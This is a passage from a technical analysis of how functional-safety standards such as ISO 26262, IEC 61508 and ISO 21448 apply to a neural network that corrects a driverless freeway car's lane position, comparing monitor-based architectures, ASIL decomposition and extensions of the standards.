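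A specification for the freeway car should therefore contain two separate requirements: ASIL D for the development of the positioning function, and at most 10⁻⁸ per hour for hazardous misleading information from all causes. An assessor can check the ASIL D requirement largely from documents, analyses and test records. Checking the integrity risk requires evidence about the position errors, and engineers disagree about whether anyone can supply it for a neural network.

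## Which assumptions about software a neural network breaks

For software, ASIL D prescribes a development process instead of a failure rate. Developers follow a fixed sequence of steps, strictly enough that few design errors should survive. Part 6 of ISO 26262 describes these steps for cars, and part 3 of IEC 61508 for industry in general. Engineers draw the sequence as a V. They refine the safety requirements into an architecture and then into small units of code down the left side. They test the units and then the assembled software up the right side, each against the matching document on the left. Each step relies on assumptions about software, and the freeway car's camera network satisfies only some of them.

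These rules apply very differently to the network's two parts, the inference code and the weights. The inference code multiplies, adds and compares numbers to turn six images and a piece of map into a position correction. The weights are the numbers, typically millions, that training produced. ISO/IEC's technical report on AI and functional safety, TR 5469, reissued unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), makes much the same distinction. Existing safety principles can often be applied to the implementation of a model, but the weights hold the knowledge about the task, and in a neural network they are often too complex for anyone to analyse.

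### What determinism means for a trained network

In principle, a neural network with fixed weights is deterministic, so the same six images, piece of map and starting position give the same correction every time. Non-determinism is still a common objection to neural networks. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, gives it as one reason why safety engineers find AI hard to accept.

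Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, makes this point for an aircraft system that detects no-entry signs on the ground, and adds that such a model's wrong answers are as systematic as its right ones. If an image with low sun produces a half-metre error in one car, the same image will produce the same error in every car with the same weights. The error behaves like a systematic failure, so it makes sense to look for a remedy in the software rules.

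In practice, the hardware can introduce small variations. Graphics processors add up thousands of products in parallel, and the order of the additions can differ from run to run. Because the processor rounds after each step, the order affects the result. In single-precision arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when calculated from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction comes first. Usually only the last digits of a score change. But if two neighbouring positions have almost equal scores, the selected position can change, which moves the correction sideways by one step of the search grid, or 0.2 metres. Developers can avoid this by choosing routines that fix the order of operations, though these usually run more slowly.

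If the network kept learning while the car was driving, its weights would change. The same image could then give different answers in May and in June, and the test records would describe a network that no longer existed. Freezing the weights at release prevents this. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) point out in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that training can also vary. Two runs on the same data can produce networks that behave alike but differ greatly inside, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. Once the developers have released one of these networks, though, it is as deterministic as any other.

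Determinism is also of limited use because a camera hardly ever records the same image twice. The light changes, dirt collects on the lens, and the car is a few centimetres further along. Developers need to know how the network responds to images that resemble the tested ones, and they cannot infer this from determinism. TR 5469 lists the apparent unpredictability of the outputs as one of five problems in verifying AI systems, while noting that the algorithm itself is deterministic. The other four are the lack of a prior specification, behaviours that developers cannot separate, limited test coverage, and drift, in which real-world conditions come to differ from the training data.

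### Requirements

The V-model assumes that developers can specify what each unit must do in enough detail to test it. This works well for positioning at the top level, where the system must keep the sideways error within 0.72 metres or raise an alert. Testers can check the error against the true position, measured by a reference receiver. Pedestrian detection, the usual example in this literature, is harder to specify and check because people can disagree about what counts as a pedestrian.

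Nobody can write the rule that leads from pixel values to "0.2 metres left". It is also hard to state for which images the network has to succeed. A program can check the condition "whenever the lane lines are visible" only if it can already recognise lane lines. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, call this a grounding problem, in which a formal rule for one concept depends on other concepts that also lack a complete definition.

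Developers choose training data and a loss function, the measure of error that training minimises, instead of writing a specification. A specification covers every input of a given kind, including inputs nobody has collected, whereas training data consist of examples. If no training drive included wet concrete at dusk, nothing defines how the network should behave in those conditions.

Salay and Czarnecki propose a requirement in two parts. One describes the data, which must cover the range of inputs and represent the riskier ones better. The other is the strongest partial specification that developers can find, a rule that every input and output must satisfy even though it does not determine the output completely. For the freeway network, one such rule follows from geometry. If the images stay the same and the rough starting position $s$ moves sideways by $d$, the car itself has not moved,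 so the correction $F$ must change by the opposite amount:

$$F(\text{images},\, s + d) = F(\text{images},\, s) - d$$

This rule should hold for shifts that match the 0.2-metre search grid, as long as both corrections stay within the one-metre search range. Testers can check it on any recorded drive without knowing the car's true position, and a violation shows that the network is faulty. But a network that places the car half a metre too far left in every image also satisfies the rule, so passing the test does not show how large the error is.

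### Architecture

In the architecture step, developers divide the software into small components, each with one job and defined interfaces, so that a reviewer can understand them one at a time. In the freeway car, the camera network, the satellite software and the filter are still separate components. Salay and colleagues also considered designs in which a single network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Any internal structure in such a network emerges from training and can change arbitrarily when the network is retrained. They recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage such designs.

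The same problem appears on a smaller scale within the camera network. In conventional software, a developer who finds that low sun causes errors can add a function for glare, trace it to a requirement and test it separately. With a neural network, the developer adds images with low sun to the training data and retrains the network, which changes weights that also affect performance in rain, in tunnels and on worn markings. Nobody can identify the part that handles glare or assume that the behaviour in rain is unchanged.

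ISO 26262 also requires the architecture to detect errors, for example through range checks, plausibility checks and external monitoring. Salay and Czarnecki judge that range checks work as before, but that plausibility checks and monitors can check only what the partial specification covers. For this network, a range check on the output would detect very few errors, because even its wrong answers lie within the one-metre search range.

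### Unit design and code review

ISO 26262 lists design principles for source code, such as initialising all variables, limiting the use of pointers and avoiding recursion. These principles have no meaning for the weights, but the inference code can satisfy them easily, since it mostly repeats the same arithmetic over blocks of memory whose size is known in advance.

Code review is affected more. In a walk-through or an inspection, reviewers read the code and compare it with the design. They can spot a swapped sign in a coordinate conversion, but they cannot find errors this way in a file of weights, because no single number is recognisably wrong. Various tools try to explain a network's answers, for instance by highlighting the parts of an image that influenced the result. They might reveal that the network had aligned the map with the shadow of a guardrail. Salay and Czarnecki accept such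 explanations as evidence only if they reflect the network's calculation. Some tools instead learn to produce the reasons a person would give, which can sound convincing even when the network reached its answer differently.

They would also require developers to choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, and to justify any other choice in the safety case. Choosing a more interpretable model can reduce accuracy, as it did when Miao and colleagues replaced learned features with recognisable map elements.

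### Structural coverage

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. Statement coverage counts the statements that ran, and branch coverage counts the decision outcomes that occurred. The strictest common measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), also requires tests to show that each condition inside a decision can independently change the decision's outcome. These measures are useful because programmers usually handle special cases in separate branches, so a branch that no test has entered may contain a special case nobody has checked.

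A simplified version of the freeway network's inference code contains three kinds of decision:

- After each layer, the code sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone.
- The search compares each of the 21 × 21 × 11 = 4,851 candidate corrections with the best one so far, and keeps the better of the two.
- Two input checks stop the calculation if a camera image or the map is missing.

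One ordinary set of six images exercises both outcomes of the first two decisions, because the thousands of intermediate values computed from it include positive and negative numbers, and some candidates beat the best so far while others do not. A second test omits an image and a third omits the map. These three tests give the developers 100 per cent branch coverage.

Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would make the network's positions worthless, but the same three tests would still reach 100 per cent coverage. The coverage figure therefore contains no information about the weights.

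Counting individual branches also misses their combinations. Which values the network passes on and which it sets to zero determine the calculation it performs on an image, much as the path through the branches does in a conventional program. With only 300 such values, there are up to $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, combinations. Many of these can never occur, but real networks have far more values, and no test programme could cover more than a tiny fraction of the combinations.

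Researchers have proposed substitutes, including an adapted form of MC/DC and neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates. Neuron coverage depends on the weights, but random weights also activate many neurons, so a high score is no evidence that the positions are right. TR 5469 attributes this difficulty to the structure of most software that learns from data, which does not resemble the structure of the problem. In conventional software, the two are similar to some degree, so tests of one also exercise the other.

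### Unit and integration tests

Tests that look only at inputs and outputs carry over better to neural networks. Developers divide the inputs into classes that the software should treat alike, such as dry roads in daylight, and test a few examples from each class and from its boundaries. This works if the software behaves similarly throughout a class. A neural network may not, because tiny changes to an image, often invisible to people, can alter its output drastically. Attackers usually have to calculate such changes, and researchers have produced the effect with stickers on real objects. According to TR 5469, hardware faults and sensor noise can also shift the output considerably. In the worst case, the freeway network could switch from a correction of one metre to the left to one metre to the right. The car can tolerate an error of 0.72 metres, and this jump would be two metres.

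ISO 26262 allows a low rate of random hardware failures because nobody can eliminate them. But it assumes developers can correct any software error they know about, so it calls for them to examine every failed test, whatever the ASIL. As Salay and Czarnecki observe, a trained network normally gets some of its test cases wrong. If 3 of 10,000 test images produce an error above 0.72 metres, the developers cannot repair just those three cases. They can retrain the network, which may correct those three but introduce errors elsewhere.

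During integration testing, developers check that the units work together. Tests of message formats, timing, memory use and processor load work the same way for hand-written and learned units. They can confirm that the network and the filter use the same coordinate system and that each correction arrives in time.

The filter also needs an expected error for each measurement, so that it can weight the measurement accordingly. An integration test can show that the filter applies these weights correctly, but not that the expected errors are right, because that depends on how often errors of each size occur across all the roads and conditions in which the car operates. This matters most for integrity, since a wrong position with a small expected error can lead to a protection level that is too low.

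ISO 26262 also requires the test environment to match the vehicle as closely as possible. Salay and Czarnecki consider this even more important for learned components, which can adapt to accidental features of their training environment, such as the camera angle. The freeway network's starting positions are another such feature. In the car, the filter supplies these positions, and its errors can be larger than those in the published test and can persist from one image to the next.

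### How many of the methods remain usable

In 2017, Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in part 6 of the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, 34 of which apply to individual units. They sorted these 34 into techniques that work unchanged for machine learning, such as boundary-value tests; techniques that need adapting, such as walk-throughs; and techniques that do not apply, such as the rule against using a variable name for several purposes. About 40 per cent of the 34 did not apply, largely because they assume a program written as a series of commands. Many techniques carried over, but most of the highly recommended ones among them belonged to the lower ASILs.

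In their 2018 report, Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods and examined what happens to verification and testing when a specification or interpretability is missing. For each ASIL $a$ they calculated

$$S(a) = \frac{\sum_m C(m)\,R(m,a)}{\sum_m R(m,a)}$$

where $C(m)$ is 1 if method $m$ is still applicable and 0 otherwise, and $R(m,a)$ is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. The averages over the four ASILs were:

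| Component | Verification methods still applicable | Testing methods still applicable |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable, but without a specification | 50% | 52% |
| With a specification, but not interpretable | 26% | 97% |

The freeway network lacks a complete specification and is not interpretable, a combination the scoring did not cover. A method must be usable under each problem to be usable under both, so at most 26 per cent of the verification methods and 52 per cent of the testing methods, by weight, can remain. These percentages measure how many of the methods developers can use, not how much safety the methods provide. They are also based on the first edition of the standard, which ISO replaced with a second edition in 2018.

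The two studies recommend keeping a rule's purpose where its wording does not fit a neural network. For example, the rule about variable names exists to make programs easier to understand, so the standard could instead require any accepted technique that improves clarity.

### IEC 61508-3 and its entry on artificial intelligence

Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the technique tables of IEC 61508-3:2010 row by row. Most rows carry the same comment, that the technique is applicable to AI as well. This does not mean that a neural network can comply with the standard. The annex deals only with elements that existing standards can already handle (TR 5469's Class I), and deep networks more likely fall outside that group. The annex is most informative where it separates general-purpose software, such as numerical libraries, from the trained model:

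| Technique in IEC 61508-3 | Libraries and other general-purpose code | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable programming language, coding standards | Applicable | Very difficult |
| Tracing system safety requirements to software requirements | As for conventional software | Sometimes hard, because the requirement itself is hard to define |
| Full structural coverage | Applicable | Possible for the code that describes the model, but less informative |
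| Limits on module size and complexity | Applicable | Needs new measures, such as the number of nodes, connections or layers |

According to the annex, some formal verification (mathematical proof that software has a stated property) is possible, but hardly for a whole AI system. A few entries are debatable. For example, the annex calls stateless design, in which software keeps no memory between calculations, inappropriate for AI elements, but a network that processes each set of images separately is stateless.

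The fifth entry in the table of software architecture techniques has had more influence than the other rows, because engineers often cite it as a ban on AI. Its title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and its neighbours include fault detection, recovery mechanisms and graceful degradation, so it concerns AI used to correct faults in a running system. An Analog Devices blog post, which applies the entry to AI in general, summarises its grades as no recommendation for or against at SIL 1 and "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. The entry would cover a network that decided how to reconfigure the positioning system after the satellite receiver had failed, but it does not cover the freeway car's network, which measures position in normal operation.

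Even where the entry applies, IEC 61508 lets developers use a technique marked "not recommended" if they record their reasons and the assessor agrees. Part 7 of the standard, which describes the techniques, allows for AI to support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way" in diverse channels, in a passage that Analog Devices quotes. But the entry's narrow scope does not mean that other uses of AI are permitted. The freeway network would still have to satisfy the rest of part 3, including the requirement for a specification.

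The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 offers little further help. *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, from KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, found no usable information in the standard on how to handle AI, and no plan to add any in the revision then under way. That has since changed. TR 5469 describes the entry on fault correction as under review. In the draft third edition, which the British standards body BSI lists on its consultation page as *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the scope now refers to classes of AI software and cites TR 5469 and a newer series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, for details.

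### What applies unchanged

The inference code is ordinary software. Developers can specify it exactly, because arithmetic determines the correct result for given weights and inputs. They can review, analyse and test it as strictly as ASIL D requires. It is also useful to run the same images through the training software and the car's software and compare the results, which may differ because developers often convert a network to a more compact number format before installing it.

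Hardware requirements stay the same too, including the failure-rate targets in part 5 of ISO 26262. They matter because memory faults can corrupt a network's weights. In the common 32-bit format, flipping one particular bit changes a weight of 0.5 to about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Error-detecting codes protect stored weights from such faults just as they protect other data.

Tools need attention because a faulty tool can corrupt the product without anyone changing the source code. This also applies to conventional software, but the evidence can be harder to obtain for a neural network. TR 5469 notes that developers typically train with off-the-shelf frameworks such as TensorFlow, which are difficult to certify. It describes TensorRT, which converts the finished model for use in the vehicle, as certified. Such a certificate covers the conversion of the weights but does not establish whether the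 original weights were good.

Configuration control means keeping track of exactly which version of each part is in a product. For the freeway network, the record has to include the weights, the training data, the training settings and the converted file in the car. Without this record, an assessor could not tell whether the weights in the car are the ones the test reports cover. A new set of weights is a software change even if the code stays the same, so developers have to analyse its impact and verify the network again.

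## First view: keep the network outside the certified function

An assessor can apply the software rules to the inference code but has no good way to apply them to the weights. One response is to make no safety claim for the weights. The network may make the position estimate more accurate, but the safety case relies on conventional parts, which must detect a dangerous error and bring the car to a safe state whatever the network outputs.

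The idea takes several forms. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind BMW's first Level 3 system. In its example architecture, a "comfort channel" drives the car in normal operation but is not safety-critical, because separate checks can override it. NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicles Safety Report* recommends combining generative AI with uncertainty estimates and guardrails. Swift Navigation (2026), which sells satellite positioning, wants satellites to replace optical sensors for lane-level positioning, leaving those sensors to look for obstacles.

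This approach is practical because car makers don't have to wait for a new standard. They can buy certified satellite positioning today. They can also retrain the network without recertifying the monitor, as long as the monitor's assumptions about the network still hold.

### A primary channel with a monitor

In the simplest arrangement for the freeway car, the camera network and the filter form the primary channel, which supplies the position used for steering. A monitor computes a second position and a protection level from satellite, inertial and wheel-speed data. It raises an alert if the two positions are too far apart or if the protection level is too large.

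An undetected dangerous error then occurs only if the primary channel and the monitor fail at the same time. If the primary channel exceeded the 0.72-metre limit once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor missed one such error in 100,000, the combined rate would be 10⁻⁸ per hour, the target from the risk allocation. The multiplication is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail in the situations that cause the network to fail than in others.

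The monitor also needs its own filter. If it took its starting position from the primary filter, a wrong camera measurement would shift both positions together and the comparison would not reveal the error.

A monitor can only reduce availability. The car may use the network's position only while the monitor can confirm it, so a better network increases availability only by failing the monitor's checks less often.

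### Comparing two channels and voting among three

Two channels can also check each other as equals. If they disagree, the comparison does not show which is wrong, so the car has to stop relying on both. The dangerous case is when both agree on a wrong position, for example because they use the same outdated map.

With three channels, the system can take the middle value. If two of the three values are within some distance of the true position, so is the middle value, whatever the third value is. Suppose the camera network is 1.1 metres too far left, a lidar channel 0.1 metres too far left, and the satellite channel 0.3 metres too far right. The middle value is the lidar's, and the car is safe. But if the satellite channel is 1.5 metres too far left, the middle value is the camera network's, which is 1.1 metres too far left. If the satellite channel's protection level is 2 metres, its error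 is still within its stated bound, so taking the middle value would fail even though only the camera network had malfunctioned.

The same choices arise for alerts. Engineers name an arrangement by how many of its channels must act, so in a "one out of two" (1oo2) arrangement, either of two monitors can raise the alert. The figures below assume that each monitor misses one dangerous error in 1,000, gives a false alert in one check in 1,000, and fails independently of the others.

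| Arrangement | Dangerous errors missed | False alerts | Failed channels it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| Either of two (1oo2) | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 500 | 1 |
| Both of two (2oo2) | about 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Two of three (2oo3) | about 3 in 1,000,000 | about 3 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Risknowlogy's *HFT for Safety Availability, HFTs for Process Availability*, written for industrial plants, warns that engineers often choose 1oo2 over 2oo3 because both tolerate one dangerous failure, but overlook how often 1oo2 stops the process. In a car, such a stop can be dangerous. Becker and colleagues rated the sudden loss of lane centring ASIL D when nobody is supervising.

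### What happens after the alert

A fail-safe system may stop working after a fault, provided it ends in a safe state. A fail-operational system keeps working, and a fail-degraded one keeps working with reduced performance. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* that publications on automated driving widely use these terms without defining them, and that automotive safety standards mostly do the same. The distinction matters because ISO 26262 was developed around functions that can stop producing output after a fault. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) identifies this as a tacit assumption of the standard that does not hold for automated vehicles.

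The freeway car takes 12 seconds and 217 metres to brake from 130 kilometres per hour at 3 metres per second squared. If it has only inertial and wheel-speed data during that time, and its heading is wrong by a tenth of a degree, it will be 0.38 metres off to the side when it stops on a straight road. If it first holds its speed for ten seconds so that a driver can take over, the same heading error puts it 1.0 metre off, which is more than the alert limit. Any position error already present at the start adds to these figures. Even if the positioning engine is fail-safe, the car needs some other way to stay in its lane until it stops.

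Lower speed makes this far easier. BMW's system works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. From that speed, the same braking takes less than 6 seconds and covers 46 metres. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that makes a controlled stop in its own lane when the driver does not respond.

The nominal, degraded and fallback states proposed for road tunnels can be adapted to the freeway car's two channels. The nominal state then also requires the network and the monitor to agree. If the car loses a positioning source, such as satellite signals, it enters the degraded state, slows down and asks the driver to take over. If the two positions contradict each other, it enters the fallback state and stops using an inertial estimate. That estimate starts from a position saved before the contradiction arose, because otherwise it would include the error that triggered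 the fallback.

The system also needs a rule for returning to the nominal state. At a tunnel exit, a reflected satellite signal can produce a position that is steady but wrong. If the filter accepted it at once, the car's estimated position would jump sideways. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* proposes that the filter use the returning satellite position only after it has matched the predicted position over several successive measurements and passed checks against the map, the vehicle's motion and the clock. The filter would then increase its weight gradually. The proposal comes without test results, and developers would still have to set the number of measurements and the tolerance.

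### Splitting an ASIL D requirement

ASIL decomposition lets developers replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones, each at a lower ASIL, if sufficiently independent elements fulfil them. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the permitted splits. In its notation, the letter in brackets is the ASIL of the original requirement, and QM means ordinary quality management.

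| Split of ASIL D | Possible use in the freeway car | What the network has to meet |
|---|---|---|
| D(D) + QM(D) | A conventional monitor at ASIL D checks the network's position | Ordinary quality management |
| C(D) + A(D) | A satellite channel at ASIL C and a camera channel at ASIL A check each other | ASIL A |
| B(D) + B(D) | A satellite channel and a camera channel, both at ASIL B, check each other | ASIL B |

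Only the split into D(D) and QM(D) keeps the network outside the certified function, and it requires the monitor to meet the full ASIL D safety requirement. A maker could split that requirement again between two conventional monitors, each at B(D), and leave the network at QM. In the other two rows, the network still has to satisfy less strict software rules that do not fit it.

ASIL decomposition is valid only if the elements are sufficiently independent and each can meet the original requirement by itself. If the elements are not sufficiently independent, both requirements keep the original ASIL, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains. For the freeway car, the second condition means the monitor alone must prevent an undetected error above 0.72 metres. A satellite channel that is reliable only to 2 metres does not qualify, however carefully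 its developers wrote the software.

Companies do not always apply ASIL decomposition as intended. In *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), D'Ambrosio and Debouk, who took part in writing the standard, describe designers who build systems from the bottom up and try to reach a target ASIL by combining components that already have ASIL ratings. Putting an ASIL B satellite receiver and an ASIL B camera in the same car does not by itself achieve ASIL D. D'Ambrosio and Debouk also stress that decomposition concerns systematic failures, so it does not lower the requirements for random hardware failures.

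### The counterpart in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 has separate rules for these two kinds of failure. For hardware, it sets a minimum hardware fault tolerance, which is the number of faults a subsystem can have and still perform its function (the last column of the table of arrangements above). Lundteigen and Rausand write in *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints* that this minimum is meant to stop developers from using overly optimistic failure rates to justify an architecture that is too simple.

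The standard offers two routes to the minimum. One depends on the share of failures that are safe and on how complex the device is. The other relies on reliability data. According to a summary by the instrument maker PR electronics, the minimum under this second route is 2 for SIL 4, 1 for SIL 3, and 1 for SIL 2 if the function works continuously or often. If the freeway car's alert function had to meet SIL 3 by this route, neither a single monitor nor two monitors that had to agree before raising an alert would be enough.

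Two computers running the same network would give a hardware fault tolerance of 1, but low sun would cause the same error in both. For systematic failures, developers rate each element's systematic capability on a scale from 1 to 4. Two sufficiently independent elements with capability $N$ can together count as $N+1$, as the chip maker Microchip explains, but developers may use this step only once. Two channels of capability 2 could therefore support a SIL 3 function, but developers could not reach SIL 3 by combining four channels of capability 1 in two steps.

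### Voting with measured performance

Decomposition assumes that each channel meets its requirement unless it has a fault, but a camera or lidar channel sometimes misses an object without one. Werling and colleagues address this by measuring how often each channel fails to meet its requirement and calculating how the misses affect the whole vehicle.

Their simplest example has three sensors that look for pedestrians, with braking if at least two detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. A sensor that has never missed may still do so, so they estimate the probabilities as 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. For independent sensors, the probability that at least two miss is

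$$p = p_1p_2 + p_1p_3 + p_2p_3 - 2p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1\times10^{-5}$$

Testing the finished system as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same figure, a hundred times as many. The smaller number of tests is enough only if the sensors fail independently. If heavy spray, for example, blinded two sensors together in one encounter in 10,000, the probability of a miss would be about ten times higher.

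In a longer example, a car meets a stopped vehicle partly blocking its lane. This happens once in 50 hours, and a collision is fatal one time in ten. To keep deaths from this scenario below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the car may fail to react at most five times in 10 million encounters. Showing this directly would take about two million failure-free trials, which is impractical for such a rare event. The design therefore uses separate radar, camera and lidar channels, each with its own safety check, and brakes when two of the three trigger it. The engineers measure the distance at which each channel detects the obstacle, since a late detection can still reduce the impact speed. They then simulate 100,000 encounters with varying speeds and conditions.

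The first design fails because its simulated rate of severe or fatal injuries is 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about seven times the rate for human drivers, which the example uses as the limit for all scenarios combined. Higher speed shortens the detection distance in all three channels and lengthens the braking distance. The remedy is a simple rule limiting how much faster the car may go than the traffic in neighbouring lanes. Werling and colleagues warn that the numbers are illustrative, but the example shows that voting does not remove a weakness that all channels share.

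The framework supports the first view only in part. The voter and the safety checks are simple conventional software, but the three tracking channels are neural networks, trained on separately collected data. Because no channel meets the safety requirement with certainty, the conditions for decomposition are not met, and every channel keeps the original ASIL B. The networks that matter for safety are therefore inside the certified function. The obstacle example also leaves out errors in the lane estimate, which the car derives from camera, map and satellite data, so it provides no figure for the freeway car's problem.

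Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, propose the opposite, putting the redundancy inside one large network. Separate branches process the camera and lidar data, and the network combines them in a shared internal representation that replaces the voter. They leave it to future work to verify that the branches are independent. Because the combining stage is also learned, this design has no conventional part that could support the safety claim.

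### What certified positioning products cover

Vehicle makers already expect more than coordinates from a positioning supplier. A study for the European Space Agency by Säger, Mänz and Halft (2026), in *ESA NAVISP EL1-115 ADAS Technology and PNT*, found that vehicle platforms need outputs with confidence, integrity and fallback information. Several suppliers offer products with a functional safety certificate, among them Swift Navigation, u-blox's *u-safe*, Trimble (2023) and Hexagon's *SPAN Enterprise software positioning engine*. The companies describe their products as follows:

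| Product | Part of the positioning system | Status under ISO 26262, according to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Swift's Skylark | Correction service | Certified to ASIL B(D) |
| Swift's Starling | Positioning engine | "Built to" ASIL B |
| u-blox's u-safe | Receiver, corrections and engine | Certified to ASIL B |
| u-blox's ZED-A20K | Receiver module | Raw measurements comply with ASIL B(D), position output is QM |
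| Trimble's engine | Positioning engine | Certified to ASIL C |
| Hexagon's SPAN Enterprise | Positioning engine | Certified to ASIL B |

Swift Navigation's *Accurate and Reliable Vehicle Positioning* (2025) describes Skylark as certified but Starling, which computes the car's position, only as built to the standard. According to u-blox (2026), the ZED-A20K module outputs raw satellite data for safety use and a high-performance position that has no ASIL, so a car that steers by the module's own position is using the uncertified output. The engines from Swift, u-blox and Hexagon combine satellite, inertial and vehicle-sensor data, so their certificates do not cover a camera network that a carmaker adds.

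Skylark is the clearest working example of the first view, although the uncertified part is not described as a neural network. According to AWS, which hosts the service, software developed under ordinary quality management generates the corrections, and two independent integrity chains check them. The chains use separate networks of ground stations and run on different types of processor. Swift says it tested the monitors against 11 types of event, such as satellite clock jumps and disturbances in the upper atmosphere, and injected more than 1,000 faults into each monitor. The assessment company UL Solutions found the service compliant in April 2024.

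Skylark flags data as invalid or not monitored, and the certificate assumes that the vehicle reads these flags and responds to them. If the freeway car's software ignored an "invalid" flag, the car could use bad corrections from a certified service. u-blox's *Safe GNSS positioning* (2026) makes the same point about IEC 61508, under which the integrator has to prove the SIL for the complete system.

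For u-safe, u-blox gives a typical horizontal error below 10 centimetres, which is usually good enough to keep the car in its lane. But the protection level, the error bound the company vouches for, is 2 to 5 metres at an integrity risk of up to 10⁻⁷ per hour. That risk is ten times the freeway car's target. An alert may take up to 5 seconds, while a car drifting at 0.4 metres per second reaches the lane line in 2.2 seconds. Swift advertises a protection level down to 1 metre, also at 10⁻⁷ per hour.

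### When only the network can measure the position within the lane

Skylark's monitors work because ground stations stand at surveyed positions, so the software can compare satellite signals with a known truth. A moving car has no such reference. What its monitor can guarantee follows from a simple inequality. If $T$ is the largest disagreement that the monitor accepts, and $PL$ is the monitor's own protection level, then

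$$\text{error of the network's position} \;\le\; T + PL$$

as long as the monitor's protection level holds. To keep the error within 0.72 metres, $T$ and $PL$ together must not exceed 0.72. With a protection level of 1 metre, this is impossible even if the two positions agree exactly. The sideways part of a protection level can be smaller than the whole, but u-safe's best figure would have to shrink by almost two thirds before leaving any room for disagreement.

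The main objection to the first view is that the network can become part of the safety function even if the documents label it QM. Suppose the network is the only part of the car that can measure a sideways position to within 0.72 metres. The monitor can then either alert almost all the time, which makes lane keeping useless, or give no alert when the car is 1.10 metres off. If the maker chooses the second option, only the network's own correctness keeps the car in its lane.

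A conventional monitor with better sensing would avoid this problem. It could match lidar scans to the map using hand-written geometric code, which an assessor can review line by line. But worn markings, spray and an outdated map can mislead hand-written software too, and the maker would have to show how often this happens. The objection is also weaker for learned components that do a different task, such as classifying satellite signals. If a classifier wrongly discards good satellites, the conventional engine computes a larger protection level from those that remain, which reduces availability rather than safety. If it keeps a bad satellite, the engine's own fault detection may still find it, provided the engine does not treat the classifier's approval as evidence that the signal is good.

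Supporters can reply that a monitor need not check the full requirement. With a 1-metre protection level and an accepted disagreement of 1 metre, the satellite monitor reliably detects when the network has placed the car in the wrong lane, because a 3.6-metre error produces a disagreement of at least 2.6 metres. This includes the case where the network starts a whole lane off and picks the best of its wrong candidates. Other monitors can check the car's behaviour. Werling and colleagues regard a limit on steering force, similar to the steering cap on the roadworks vehicle, as a suitable ASIL D mechanism for supervised lane keeping. The driver handles the gentler departures, and the maker can use road tests to show that these are rare enough, for instance one in 1,000 hours.

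Werling and colleagues reject this division of labour for unsupervised driving because no driver is there to handle what the limiter lets through. An obstacle check can prevent some of the resulting collisions, but it does not keep the car in its lane. The satellite monitor that detects when the position is in the wrong lane can still accept an error of 1.10 metres if its own position is off by only 0.1 metres in the same direction. For sideways errors between 0.72 and 2 metres, the maker of a driverless freeway car needs either a more precise conventional monitor or evidence of how often the network makes such errors.

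## Second view: extend the standards to cover the network

If the satellite monitor accepts errors between 0.72 and 2 metres, the camera network still has to meet part of the safety requirement. Supporters of the second view consider this acceptable if the network's developers control the data, training and testing as strictly as other developers control code.

Standards committees have already written many of the rules that covering the network would require, in ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the draft third edition of IEC 61508.

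### Hazards without a fault

In ISO 21448, a hazard starts with an insufficiency in the design, which stays harmless until a triggering condition exposes it. The insufficiency can lie in the specification or in the system's technical capability, and the freeway network has one of each. Its developers specified a search range of one metre, but after a tunnel the filter's position can be off by a whole lane. All the network's candidates are then wrong, and it returns the best of them, as designed. In low sun, the specification is adequate, but the network cannot meet it.

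Other causes of a wrong position belong under ISO 26262:

| Cause of the wrong position | Standard and type of cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A memory fault changes a weight | ISO 26262, random hardware failure | Error-detecting codes |
| A programmer swaps two coordinates in the inference code | ISO 26262, systematic failure | Correct the code |
| The starting position is outside the search range | ISO 21448, insufficient specification | A wider search, or a "no match" output |
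| Low sun washes out the lane lines | ISO 21448, performance insufficiency | More data, another sensor, or no lane keeping in low sun |

Some causes are harder to classify. If engineers miscalibrate a camera while collecting training data, their mistake is much like a programming error, but it results in a network that performs poorly.

Once analysts have found an insufficiency and its trigger, they rate the severity and controllability of the resulting hazardous event. If the event could injure someone and people could not reliably avert it, the developers must define an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk. They can require that the new system be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces, that its benefits outweigh any new risks, or that the risk be as low as reasonably practicable. They then break the criterion down into measurable validation targets for particular classes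 of scenario. They must also search for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of yet, for instance by driving on many different roads.

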